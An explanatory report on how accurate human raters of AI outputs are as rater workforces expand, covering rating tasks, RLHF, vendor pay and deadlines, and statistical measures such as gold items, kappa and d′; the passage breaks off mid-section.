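# How accurate human raters of AI outputs are as their workforces grow and get less training

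## What human raters do and what counts as a rating error

Companies pay human raters to judge the outputs of AI systems. A rater might pick the better of two chatbot answers, check a claim, or mark a reply as dangerous. AI developers use these judgements to train and test their models, so a rater's mistakes can affect a model's behaviour and the figures a developer publishes about it. Other names for raters include annotator, labeler, evaluator and AI trainer. Vendors, which hire or contract raters on a developer's behalf, handle much of the work.

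Project Lily, OpenAI's programme for reviewing real ChatGPT conversations, is a current example. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that hundreds of contractors do this work. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT answers. According to *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, Punto Informatico's Italian summary of the same reporting, the contractor compares four answers, notes at least three points on which they match or depart from the behaviour OpenAI wants, and scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve).

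### The main rating tasks

The usual way to collect training data is to have raters compare answers to the same prompt, most simply by choosing the better of two. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters do this because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. One of his examples of differences in style also works as a rating task. A user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply briskly recommends practice and sleep, while the other sympathises first and then suggests a single practice run. A rater has to prefer one even though neither contains a factual error.

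Instructions differ in how many qualities raters must judge when they compare two outputs. Raters for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI systems that judge answers, compare two responses separately on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and write two or three sentences of explanation for each. One response can be better on naturalness but worse on truthfulness. In *PADMÉ* (2026), raters compare whole conversations with AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a task, on a single named criterion. A conversation in which the agent failed its task can still be the right choice if it does better on that criterion. Raters who can't tell which conversation is better must still choose one and record their confidence as zero. Other interfaces allow a tie. If an interface has no option for a tie or a confidence rating, a guess looks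 the same as a considered judgement in the data.

Raters who score on a scale give each answer a number. On a sample five-point scale from Lambert, an answer that is partly correct but confusing earns a 2, and one that is correct, clear and notably helpful earns a 5. A single number therefore combines accuracy with clarity and usefulness. Project Lily scores also combine several qualities. Under the instruction guide that Cox quotes, an answer should give accurate help, show a grasp of the user's intent, and have a natural, suitably warm style. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), a secondhand account, adds that these reviewers do not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. If so, a high score from them is weak evidence that anyone checked the facts.

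Fact-checking is a separate task, and usually a slower one, because the rater has to look things up or already know the answer. In AIDP's *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), election officials and other experts judged chatbot answers to questions that voters might ask. A majority of the testers rated half of the answers inaccurate. The chatbots used models from January 2024, so the result is more useful as an example of the task than as a measure of current chatbots.

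Raters who mark harmful content usually answer yes-or-no questions. The contractors who worked on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, answered questions such as whether an output contained violent or sexual content, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that these questions replaced a broader label, "potentially harmful", because it made raters speculate too much about how someone would eventually use the output. Vendors write long rules to reduce such speculation. Futurism, a technology news site, describes leaked safety guidelines from the vendor Surge AI that cover medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexually explicit content. Raters can also score harm on a scale. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), they placed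 answers between "completely unsafe" and "completely safe".

A rubric is a written list of what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain or avoid. For a summary of a lease, it might require the notice period and the rent, and forbid mentioning any clause that isn't in the lease. The rater works through the list and relies less on a general impression. How much a rubric helps depends on who wrote it. In a small study for *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators chose between pairs of answers for 100 prompts. They chose correctly 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by a language model. Random picking would give about 50%. Two people are too few to fix either number precisely, but the gap is large, and it came from the rubrics, since the raters were the same.

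### From one rating to a trained model

AI developers contract with vendors to have outputs rated. The developer and the vendor agree on instructions, often long documents full of corner cases, and the vendor finds people to apply them. In Project Lily, according to Punto Informatico, the recruitment agency Crossing Hurdles passes workers to the vendor Mercor, which pays them. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as other such vendors. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* quotes the Guardian's report that thousands of workers rate and moderate the output of Gemini, Google's chatbot, and other Google AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic.

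The vendors recruit two broad kinds of rater, generalists and specialists. Mercor advertises for generalists with good writing and reasoning skills to review AI search output for errors, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. Specialists judge outputs in a field they know. One listing is for people with psychiatric expertise to compare a model's outputs with evidence-based standards of care. Job postings typically don't name the developer the work is for.

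Developers receive the ratings in batches. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the first weeks used partly to calibrate the instructions, and he expects developers to discard more of the early batches for poor quality. He also calls this stage one of the most opaque parts of the process. As a result, the fullest public account of what a developer does next is an old one, the InstructGPT paper, which documents both main uses of the ratings.

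Ouyang and colleagues used the ratings first for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that raters are likely to approve. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and the vendor Scale AI. The contractors first wrote example answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained an existing language model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers.

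Next the contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one sitting yields many comparisons. From these comparisons OpenAI trained a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The gap between two answers' numbers stands for the probability that a rater would prefer the first:

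P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the two outputs have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% probability that a rater chooses A. If A scores one point higher, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices raters made.

In the last stage, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, and the reward model scored each answer in place of human raters. Training then pushed the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting version.

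If a rater prefers a fluent answer containing a false claim to a plainer, correct one, training raises the fluent answer's score relative to the other's, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the rater was right. One such error among tens of thousands of comparisons matters little, but the reward model is likely to learn an error that many raters share. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by raters who hadn't contributed to the training data. The raters who had contributed agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

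RLHF is now only one part of training. For mathematics and similar problems, software can often check an answer, and AI systems supply some of the preference judgements that people once made. Lambert writes in the September 2026 edition of his book that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Developers also use ratings to measure how well a model performs. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the same-sized GPT-3, its predecessor, 85% of the time. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on tasks from real occupations, specialists from the relevant occupation rank pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model produced them. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average.

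*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a forerunner of InstructGPT, warned that when the same people train and test a model, a good result proves only that the model has learned to satisfy them. If they share a blind spot, training builds it into the model and the test fails to show it. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by adding raters who had produced no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original group, though they came from the same vendors.

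### Hits, misses and false alarms

In some tasks, a rater either flags an output or accepts it, and can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful or wrong output that the rater accepts. A false alarm is an acceptable output that the rater flags. The hit rate is the share of harmful or wrong outputs that the rater flags, and the miss rate is one minus the hit rate. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the rater flags. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful or wrong, and it does not depend on the rater.

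The base rate of harmful outputs strongly affects how likely a flag is to be correct. In a hypothetical example, raters review 100,000 outputs, of which 1% are harmful. They flag 80% of the harmful outputs (the hit rate) and 5% of the harmless ones (the false alarm rate). That produces 800 correct flags and 4,950 false alarms, so only about 14% of the flags are correct.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
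|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 800 (hits) | 200 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Acceptable outputs | 4,950 (false alarms) | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

The raters catch 800 harmful outputs and miss 200. They also wrongly flag 4,950 acceptable outputs, so only about 14% of their 5,750 flags are right. This happens because harmful outputs are rare, not because the raters are especially careless. Acceptable outputs outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of them produces more flags than catching 80% of the harmful ones. If 10% of the outputs were harmful, the same raters would make 8,000 correct flags and 4,500 false ones, and 64% of their flags would be right.

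The example also shows why a single accuracy figure can be misleading. These raters judge 94.85% of the outputs correctly, but someone who accepted every output without reading it would score 99% and would catch none of the bad ones.

Which error matters more depends on how the ratings are used. A developer screening training data might tolerate thousands of false alarms, which remove only some good examples, and worry about the 200 harmful outputs that stay in. False alarms do more damage when the ratings are used to estimate how often a model misbehaves. The raters here flag 5.75% of outputs, nearly six times the true rate.

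A rater choosing between two answers doesn't flag anything, so these terms don't apply directly. The rater picks either the better answer or the worse one.

### Where accuracy has a plain meaning

All of this assumes that somebody can establish which outputs are wrong or harmful, which is possible for many tasks. For example, a rater who accepts any name other than George W. Bush for the president of the United States in 2006 has made an error. Developers can test raters on such questions with gold items, which are items whose correct rating is already established.

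Other tasks have no such answer. In a dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, assessors judged a chatbot's answers to the question of whether people should stop eating beef. One called two of the answers unacceptable because they "impose a certain opinion". Another informed person might want a chatbot to take a position, and nobody could look up which of them rated correctly. A single form can include both kinds of question. For the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, experts scored eight chatbots on factuality, which they could mostly check, and on neutrality, balance and tone, where careful experts may differ.

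For questions of this second sort, researchers often report agreement, meaning how often raters give the same item the same rating. In GDPval the specialists agreed 71% of the time. Some agreement happens by chance, which a statistic called kappa corrects for, and disagreement may come from mistakes or from differences of taste. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since raters can all believe the same false claim.

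Preference ratings fall somewhere between the two sorts. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only the better of those offered. If both answers get a date wrong, a rater who picks the less misleading one has rated correctly, even though that answer is false.

Written instructions can give some matters of taste a right answer, but only relative to those instructions. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A contractor who favoured a helpful but risky answer would therefore have broken the rules only in the final evaluation.

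## How rater workforces have grown, and what changed in contracts, training and task time

OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Its projects can now include more than ten thousand, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Other developers and vendors have expanded their workforces too. Journalists and a union have described how pay, contracts, training and deadlines changed during this growth, but their accounts contain almost no measurements of accuracy.

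### Workforce sizes

Google began building a team of "super raters" in 2023. They include writers, teachers and people with advanced degrees, and most work through GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 of them, using third-party contractors to keep up with recruitment. Goreja, in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off*, relays these figures from a WIRED investigation. Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, reported from a union's federal complaint that around 1,800 GlobalLogic employees did rating, labelling and training work for Google's AI products.

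Mercor's numbers need more care because they differ widely. The vendor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a story from the Wall Street Journal. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that more than five million experts in the company's network are "getting paid to train frontier AI models".

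Few of those five million can be working at any one time. Mercor says on its website that it pays the network a total of $4 million a day, or 80 cents per person, and that average pay is more than $95 an hour. At that rate, $4 million covers at most about 42,000 hours of work, or eight-hour days for some 5,300 people. More people than that probably do some work on a given day, since many contractors work part-time, but still far fewer than five million. The network figure is better read as the number of people Mercor can recruit from.

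The payroll company Deel counted more than 70,000 people training AI systems at over 600 organisations and found that demand for the role nearly quadrupled during 2025, according to ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*. Some of these people may never rate an AI output, because Deel's category runs from basic labelling to expert feedback on medicine and economics. The total also looks low for the whole industry, given that Mercor alone hired 30,000 people in a single year. Deel's data may cover only part of the market.

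These counts can't simply be added together, because they cover different kinds of work and one person can appear in several of them. Sara Kubik, a lawyer who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, for example, had worked for Mercor and two other AI-training companies.

### Pay and contracts

Rapid hiring at GlobalLogic led to two rates of pay for the same job. Super raters on its own payroll earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those who came through subcontractors earned $18 to $22, according to Goreja's summary of the WIRED investigation. One rater, Alex, said nearly 80% of her colleagues on the project were on contracts without benefits or paid leave.

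Employees also allege that GlobalLogic regularly cut staff while hiring new people. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025), another account of the WIRED investigation, reports that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs in August 2025. When Andrew Lauzon, who had joined GlobalLogic in March 2024, asked why, he was told only that there was a "ramp-down on the project".

If the allegation is right, headcount is a poor measure of how experienced the workforce is. A team can stay at 2,000 people while raters who know the instructions well leave and newcomers replace them.

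Google spokesperson Courtenay Mencini said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors are responsible for employment and working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

Two groups of GlobalLogic raters did the same work at different pay rates, so the company could have checked whether the lower-paid group made more mistakes. The accounts of the dispute include no such check, so the pay gap is evidence of how the company treated its raters but not of how accurate they were.

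In November 2025, Mercor cut base pay for data labelers on a Meta project from $21 an hour to $16. It abruptly closed the project, Musen, and offered the workers places at the lower rate on Nova, an extremely similar project. Musen had some 5,000 labelers at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. Ngo (2025), in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, reports that the workers were told only of "project scope changes". Poor work doesn't seem to have been the reason, since one contractor recalled hearing repeatedly how happy the client was. But the client's satisfaction doesn't prove that the ratings were accurate unless Meta was checking them.

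A few raters may give bad ratings on purpose. One contractor, who has worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox that they chose responses at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. They doubted that this made much difference while hundreds of other people were also rating. This is a single anonymous account, so it does not show how common such behaviour is.

### Time per task

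Raters faced short deadlines before most of this growth. In 2023, raters at the contractors Appen and Accenture sometimes had as little as three minutes to review an answer from Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Some earned $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation. For some tasks, Google instructed raters to rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search, and its guidelines included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one training example, raters had to judge Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug.

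Guidelines like these make it harder to say who is responsible for an error. A rater who approved a wrong dose after a quick search might have followed the instructions exactly, so better training or more care wouldn't necessarily have prevented Google from receiving a wrong rating.

GlobalLogic raters worked to timers of about five minutes, according to a Particle News summary of the WIRED investigation, though a secondhand summary is weak evidence for the exact figure. The 2023 figure was two minutes shorter, but it came from a different vendor and probably from different tasks, so the difference doesn't show that Google's raters were given more time. Five minutes may be plenty for choosing the warmer of two short replies but far too little for checking a page of medical claims.

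The clearest account of deadlines tightening as a workforce grew comes from one anonymous worker, a freelance communications expert identified as Victoria. She told Bianet that soon after she joined a leading AI lab's project through a vendor, the lab sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and raters lost their pay for any task that ran over. The workforce tripled over the same period. Tasks disappeared within seconds, and her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks.

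Victoria also found the onboarding isolating, with little human guidance. She said team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changes to the guidelines, and some had "Don't tag me!" on their profiles. Raters who can't get an answer have to guess what a new rule means, and two raters may guess differently.

Bianet doesn't name the lab or the vendor, or give the time limits before and after the change, so outsiders can't check the story. Victoria thought the lab wanted so many raters that no task would ever sit idle, but she was inferring its motive.

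Even so, the pay rule she described gives raters an incentive to hurry. A rater who reaches the time limit with one claim unchecked would lose the pay for the whole task by spending two more minutes on it, but would earn the full amount by guessing and submitting on time, unless somebody caught the guess later. Her account can't show how many raters guessed or how often they guessed wrong. Experiments with time limits are better evidence on that.

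Deniz, another anonymous worker in the same article, spent two years on a team of 30 at Yandex, the Russian search company. Yandex paid its experts much less than Mercor does, but had a reputation for stable work and strong human team leaders. The project then ended without warning, by email. His experience suggests that pay alone does not reliably indicate how much support a rater gets.

### Prompts outside a rater's expertise

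In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that the instructions for GlobalLogic's raters had changed. Under the earlier guidelines, raters were to skip a task if they lacked the "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. Under the new ones, they were not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and note that the subject was outside their field. They could still skip prompts that were missing a large part of the information or had harmful content that required special consent forms.

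One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better", according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*.

Google replied that raters assess style and format as well as content. Its spokesperson Shira McNamara said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms", but in aggregate help Google measure how well its systems work. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) prints the statement and largely accepts the explanation, though it also says the change feels like a lower standard in return for more data. Google told Engadget that the new wording needn't affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only the parts they understood.

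The strength of this defence depends on the rating form. A rater with no medical training can tell whether an answer about lisinopril is readable and well organised. If the form has separate fields for format and accuracy, Google can use the format rating and ignore the accuracy rating. If it asks for one overall score, a rater who likes the layout will raise the score even when the dose is wrong. The rater's note would solve the problem if Google used it to discard the rating or to pass the prompt to a doctor, but the published statements don't explain how Google uses the notes.

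Even if Google uses these ratings only for measurement, inaccurate ratings could affect its decisions about what to fix or release.

The new rule on skipping prompts also limits what Google gains by hiring people with advanced degrees. A doctorate in history helps a rater judge an answer about the Ottoman Empire, but not one about heart failure. Skipping had let raters stay closer to the subjects they knew. How much is lost depends on how often raters had skipped prompts and whether those prompts had then gone to someone better qualified. Neither Engadget nor Android Authority gives figures for either.

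### Training, according to the workers

The Communications Workers of America (CWA) report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* offers broader evidence on training, drawn from a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 in-depth interviews. The Alphabet Workers Union, a CWA affiliate, produced the study with the advocacy group TechEquity.

Of the workers surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those given an estimated completion time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Median pay among those surveyed was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

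These answers describe how prepared the workers felt. Someone who feels undertrained may still rate correctly, and an overconfident rater may report no problem. The 87% is a share of workers rather than tasks, and a person who gets one unfamiliar task in twenty could reasonably say that it happens regularly. Some respondents may do other kinds of data work, so the figure isn't specific to people who rate chatbots.

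A union that campaigns for better conditions has an interest in finding bad ones, and the workers it reaches may not be typical. In early 2025, a GlobalLogic team lead shared the union's survey about pay and working conditions with his colleagues, according to Eidelson. If the respondents to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* were recruited in a similar way, people with complaints were probably more likely to take part.

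By a rough calculation, the true share would be about 77% if workers with inadequate training were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, and about 57% if they were five times as likely. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but if respondents answered honestly, the complaint would be common among US data workers even with a bias this strong.

The union and TechEquity go further and argue that poor control over the work leads to riskier AI systems. That may be true, but a survey and interviews can't establish it without a check on the ratings. A single survey also can't show that training got worse as workforces grew, because that would take an earlier survey with the same questions.

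### The move towards specialists

While some raters were getting tasks outside their training, developers were also paying for more expertise. The vendor Scale AI began with a large workforce labelling text and images. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 it had gradually added better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing degrees and other advanced qualifications. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, by Hornstein and Weinberg, describes strong demand for lawyers, doctors and holders of doctorates to grade AI answers. Handshake, which started as a job site for college graduates, now has annualized revenue of nearly $1 billion from AI training, up from $550 million.

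The best-paid specialists earn many times what the union's respondents did. Mercor told CBS News that its AI training jobs pay an average of $105 an hour, and its psychiatry listing offers up to $350. A dermatologist can earn up to $250 an hour and a poet $150, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Mint. Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but it is plausible, because once a model stops making mistakes that any careful reader would notice, a developer needs people who can recognise the remaining ones.

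Vendors also say they choose people carefully. Mercor, which dismisses contractors who use AI to do their rating, told Cox that it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement". It claims to accept only 1% to 2% of its global talent pool, according to Bianet. An AI avatar interviews applicants by video and assesses the technical depth of their answers, as well as their cadence, enunciation and pacing. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether this process selects for expertise or for sounding confident on camera.

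xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, changed direction especially sharply. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 members of its data annotation team, as it cut back on generalists, whom it calls "generalist AI tutors". Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025) relays the news from Business Insider and adds that xAI planned to increase its team of specialist tutors "10X". The company was looking for people in science, finance, medicine, safety and other fields. Pay for its tutors ranged from $45 to $100 an hour, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025).

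xAI's cuts removed about a third of its annotation team, according to The Decoder. That implies the team had roughly 1,500 members beforehand. About 700 of them had joined since February, Entrepreneur reported, so the team had nearly doubled in the seven months before the cuts. Workforces in this industry can grow and shrink within a year, so a headcount may be badly out of date by the next quarter.

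Just before the layoffs, xAI gave its staff skills tests meant to decide their future roles. These tests come closer to measuring ability than anything in the GlobalLogic or Mercor accounts, but the press reports don't include the scores or any evidence that people who did well on the tests also rated Grok's answers more accurately.

The shift to specialists has been interrupted at xAI, which spent the first months of 2026 recruiting accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians. By June it had paused hiring such specialists, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026).

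Generalists remain in demand elsewhere. CBS News found Mercor advertising for them at $50 an hour, compared with $16 on Nova. Across the industry in 2025, about 30% of AI trainers earned $15 to $20 an hour for annotation work, 19% earned $50 to $75, and 6% earned more than $100, according to Deel.

A larger workforce isn't necessarily less skilled. A developer can hire cardiologists to judge medical answers while giving thousands of generalists less time for other tasks. Its average rater might then look better qualified even as accuracy falls on the tasks that generalists do. Pay and degrees are only proxies for accuracy, and experiments that compare experts with other raters are a better test of what expertise adds.

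### Accuracy during an expansion

None of these news reports, company statements or surveys tracks one workforce's accuracy before, during and after an expansion, so the claim that growth has made ratings worse rests on indirect evidence. Workers report shorter deadlines and unfamiliar tasks, which plausibly cause mistakes, but none of these sources includes a count of those mistakes.

A vendor could track its raters' accuracy over time by giving them gold items of similar difficulty every month. It would need to report new and experienced raters separately, because the average can fall without anyone getting worse. Suppose 500 experienced raters judge 90% of the gold items correctly, and the vendor adds 1,500 newcomers who judge 80% correctly. If everyone does the same amount of work, the workforce's accuracy drops from 90% to 82.5%.

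How accuracy changes after the drop matters more than the drop itself. If the newcomers reach 90% after two months of practice, the expansion lowered accuracy only temporarily. If they stay at 80%, the vendor may need to change its hiring or training. If the experienced raters also become less accurate, the cause is more likely to be something that affects everyone, such as a shorter time limit. A single average from after the expansion can't distinguish between these cases.

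Some of the necessary data probably exists already. Contractors on OpenAI's projects review other contractors' work, according to the documents that Cox obtained, and repeated reviews of the same people could show whether their ratings were getting better or worse.

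## How a rater's accuracy is measured

A vendor can compare a rater's work with answers known to be correct, with other raters' work, or with the rater's own earlier ratings. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), following the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, calls these comparisons accuracy, reproducibility and stability. Only the first comparison measures accuracy directly, and someone has to establish the correct answers beforehand.

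### Gold items

The direct way to measure a rater's accuracy is to mix gold items, which have known answers, into their ordinary work and count how many they get right. The score can be no more reliable than the answer key, and a key is hardest to write for comparisons between two chatbot answers, because people's tastes differ.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that gold items for such comparisons need a near-certain answer and the same format as everything else the rater sees. They suggest using a reward model to select the comparisons with the clearest winner, then having experts remove the doubtful ones. In most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model's ranking matched the human label on more than 90% of the comparisons where its confidence was highest. The experts are needed because a few of the selected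 comparisons could still have wrong answers.

Errors in the answer key distort raters' scores. If the key is wrong on 10% of two-way choices, a perfect rater scores 90%, and a rater who is right 80% of the time scores about 74%. A rater who shares the key-writer's mistakes will outscore an otherwise identical rater who doesn't.

Liu and colleagues tested their approach on 90 raters recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Some gold items looked like ordinary comparisons, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Raters who answered all their gold items correctly were also more accurate on the other comparisons, and the difference was larger with the ordinary-looking items. An instruction item mostly tests whether the rater is reading. But even the ordinary-looking items have obvious winners, so a score on them probably overstates accuracy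 on comparisons where the two outputs are close in quality.

Raters can fail even easy checks. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 people to mark errors in short AI-written hotel descriptions. Two of the ten descriptions each person saw were checks, and one of these described a Dubai hotel with views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the raters passed, even though they were offered a bonus for passing.

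Scores from a small number of gold items are also imprecise. The usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of gold items the rater got right and n is the number of items. With 50 items and 80% correct, the margin is about 11 points, so the rater's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. That is too wide to tell an 80% rater from a 70% one. Suppose a vendor keeps everyone who gets at least 38 of the 50 right. It would dismiss about 19% of its 80% raters and keep about 22% of its 70% raters.

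Halving the margin of error in a rater's measured accuracy takes four times as many gold items. With 200 items, the margin is about 5.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a rater who is 80% accurate and one who is 70% accurate, the vendor would need to give each of them roughly 290 items. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred, which is enough to catch someone who is guessing but not to rank competent raters.

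The formula also assumes that raters try equally hard whatever the test. Liu and colleagues show that if a bonus depends on passing, a rater can save effort by aiming to pass only narrowly. Uncertainty about who passes then falls much more slowly with extra gold items than standard statistics would predict.

The sample problem is worse when errors are rare. If 1% of outputs are harmful, about 60% of random sets of 50 will contain no harmful outputs and so can't test a rater's hit rate. Experts would have to check about 5,000 randomly sampled outputs to find 50 harmful ones to use as gold items. A vendor can save money by writing harmful examples itself or searching for suspicious outputs, but these may be easier to spot than the harmful outputs raters see in ordinary work.

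### Agreement and chance

Agreement needs no answer key, so it is cheaper to measure. Percentage agreement is the number of items to which two raters gave the same rating, divided by the number they both rated. Cohen's kappa then adjusts that figure for chance:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. When raters either flag or accept each output, C is the product of the two raters' flagging rates plus the product of their accepting rates. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

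Suppose two raters judge 1,000 outputs. Both flag the same 10, each flags another 10 that the other doesn't, and neither flags the remaining 970. They agree on 980 outputs, or 98%. But each rater flags only 2% of the outputs, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.08%. Correcting for this gives a kappa of (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. Kappa better reflects the raters' agreement on what to flag, since they agreed on only 10 of the 30 outputs that either of them flagged.

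When almost every item gets the same rating, kappa can become useless. Two annotators checked 200 pairs of situations for *PairPref* (2026), a test of how AI models use what they know about a person's preferences. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0, because a rater who accepts everything agrees with the other rater exactly as often as chance predicts. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which only one of 100 posts is hateful. One rater finds it and the other misses it, so kappa is again 0, even though the first rater made no mistakes.

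The base rate can therefore change kappa without any change in the raters. Two people who work independently, each with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, will have a kappa of 0.64 if half the outputs are harmful, but only 0.25 if 5% are. A vendor that moves the same team from a difficult set of outputs to ordinary traffic could see kappa fall sharply and wrongly conclude that the team had got worse.

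Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea as kappa but also works with more than two raters, with missing ratings and with scales. On a five-point scale, it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. It calculates chance agreement from all raters' pooled ratings, so a difference in how often two raters flag lowers alpha more than it lowers kappa. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used alpha because its raters scored the similarity of AI answers on a five-point scale and didn't all see the same pairs. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form but 0.33 for similarity of meaning, which takes more interpretation to judge.

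### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) notes that two people who gave the wrong answer every time on a yes-or-no task would have perfect chance-corrected agreement. Less extreme cases are common. If two raters are each 80% accurate and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 4% of items. If certain items mislead everyone, that share can reach 20%, which raises agreement.

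Discussion between raters can also raise agreement. In *Tackling Hate Speech*, raters of social media posts in Myanmar went through rounds of peer feedback, and average agreement within pairs rose from 68.75% to 93%. Agreement figures can't show whether the raters learned to apply the definition of hate speech correctly or adopted one another's mistakes.

Timing seems to matter too. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all the raters labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. The gap could reflect a difference in quality, as the title implies, but it could also arise if raters sat together and compared answers, or if the tweets themselves differed.

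Low agreement doesn't prove that raters did bad work, either. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, close to the 71% among specialists in GDPval. Kappa, in a version for several raters, was 0.43. It was higher for law (0.50) than for the arts (0.35), as one would expect if some of the disagreement is about taste.

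The paper calls 71.4% a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels. That seems too strong, because a model could learn to predict which report most experts prefer, and agree with the majority more often than two individual experts agree with each other.

### Discrimination and threshold

A rater's hit rate, the share of bad outputs they flag, isn't enough to show how good they are, since anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything. Signal detection theory distinguishes between discrimination, which is how well a rater can tell good outputs from bad ones, and threshold, which is how suspicious the rater must be before flagging an output.

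The theory assumes that every output gives the rater some degree of suspicion. Harmful outputs cause more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, and within each group the amounts follow a bell curve of the same width. The rater flags whatever exceeds the threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

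The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0. For a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. A rater who flags harmful and acceptable outputs equally often has a d′ of 0.

Three raters with the same discrimination can have very different results:

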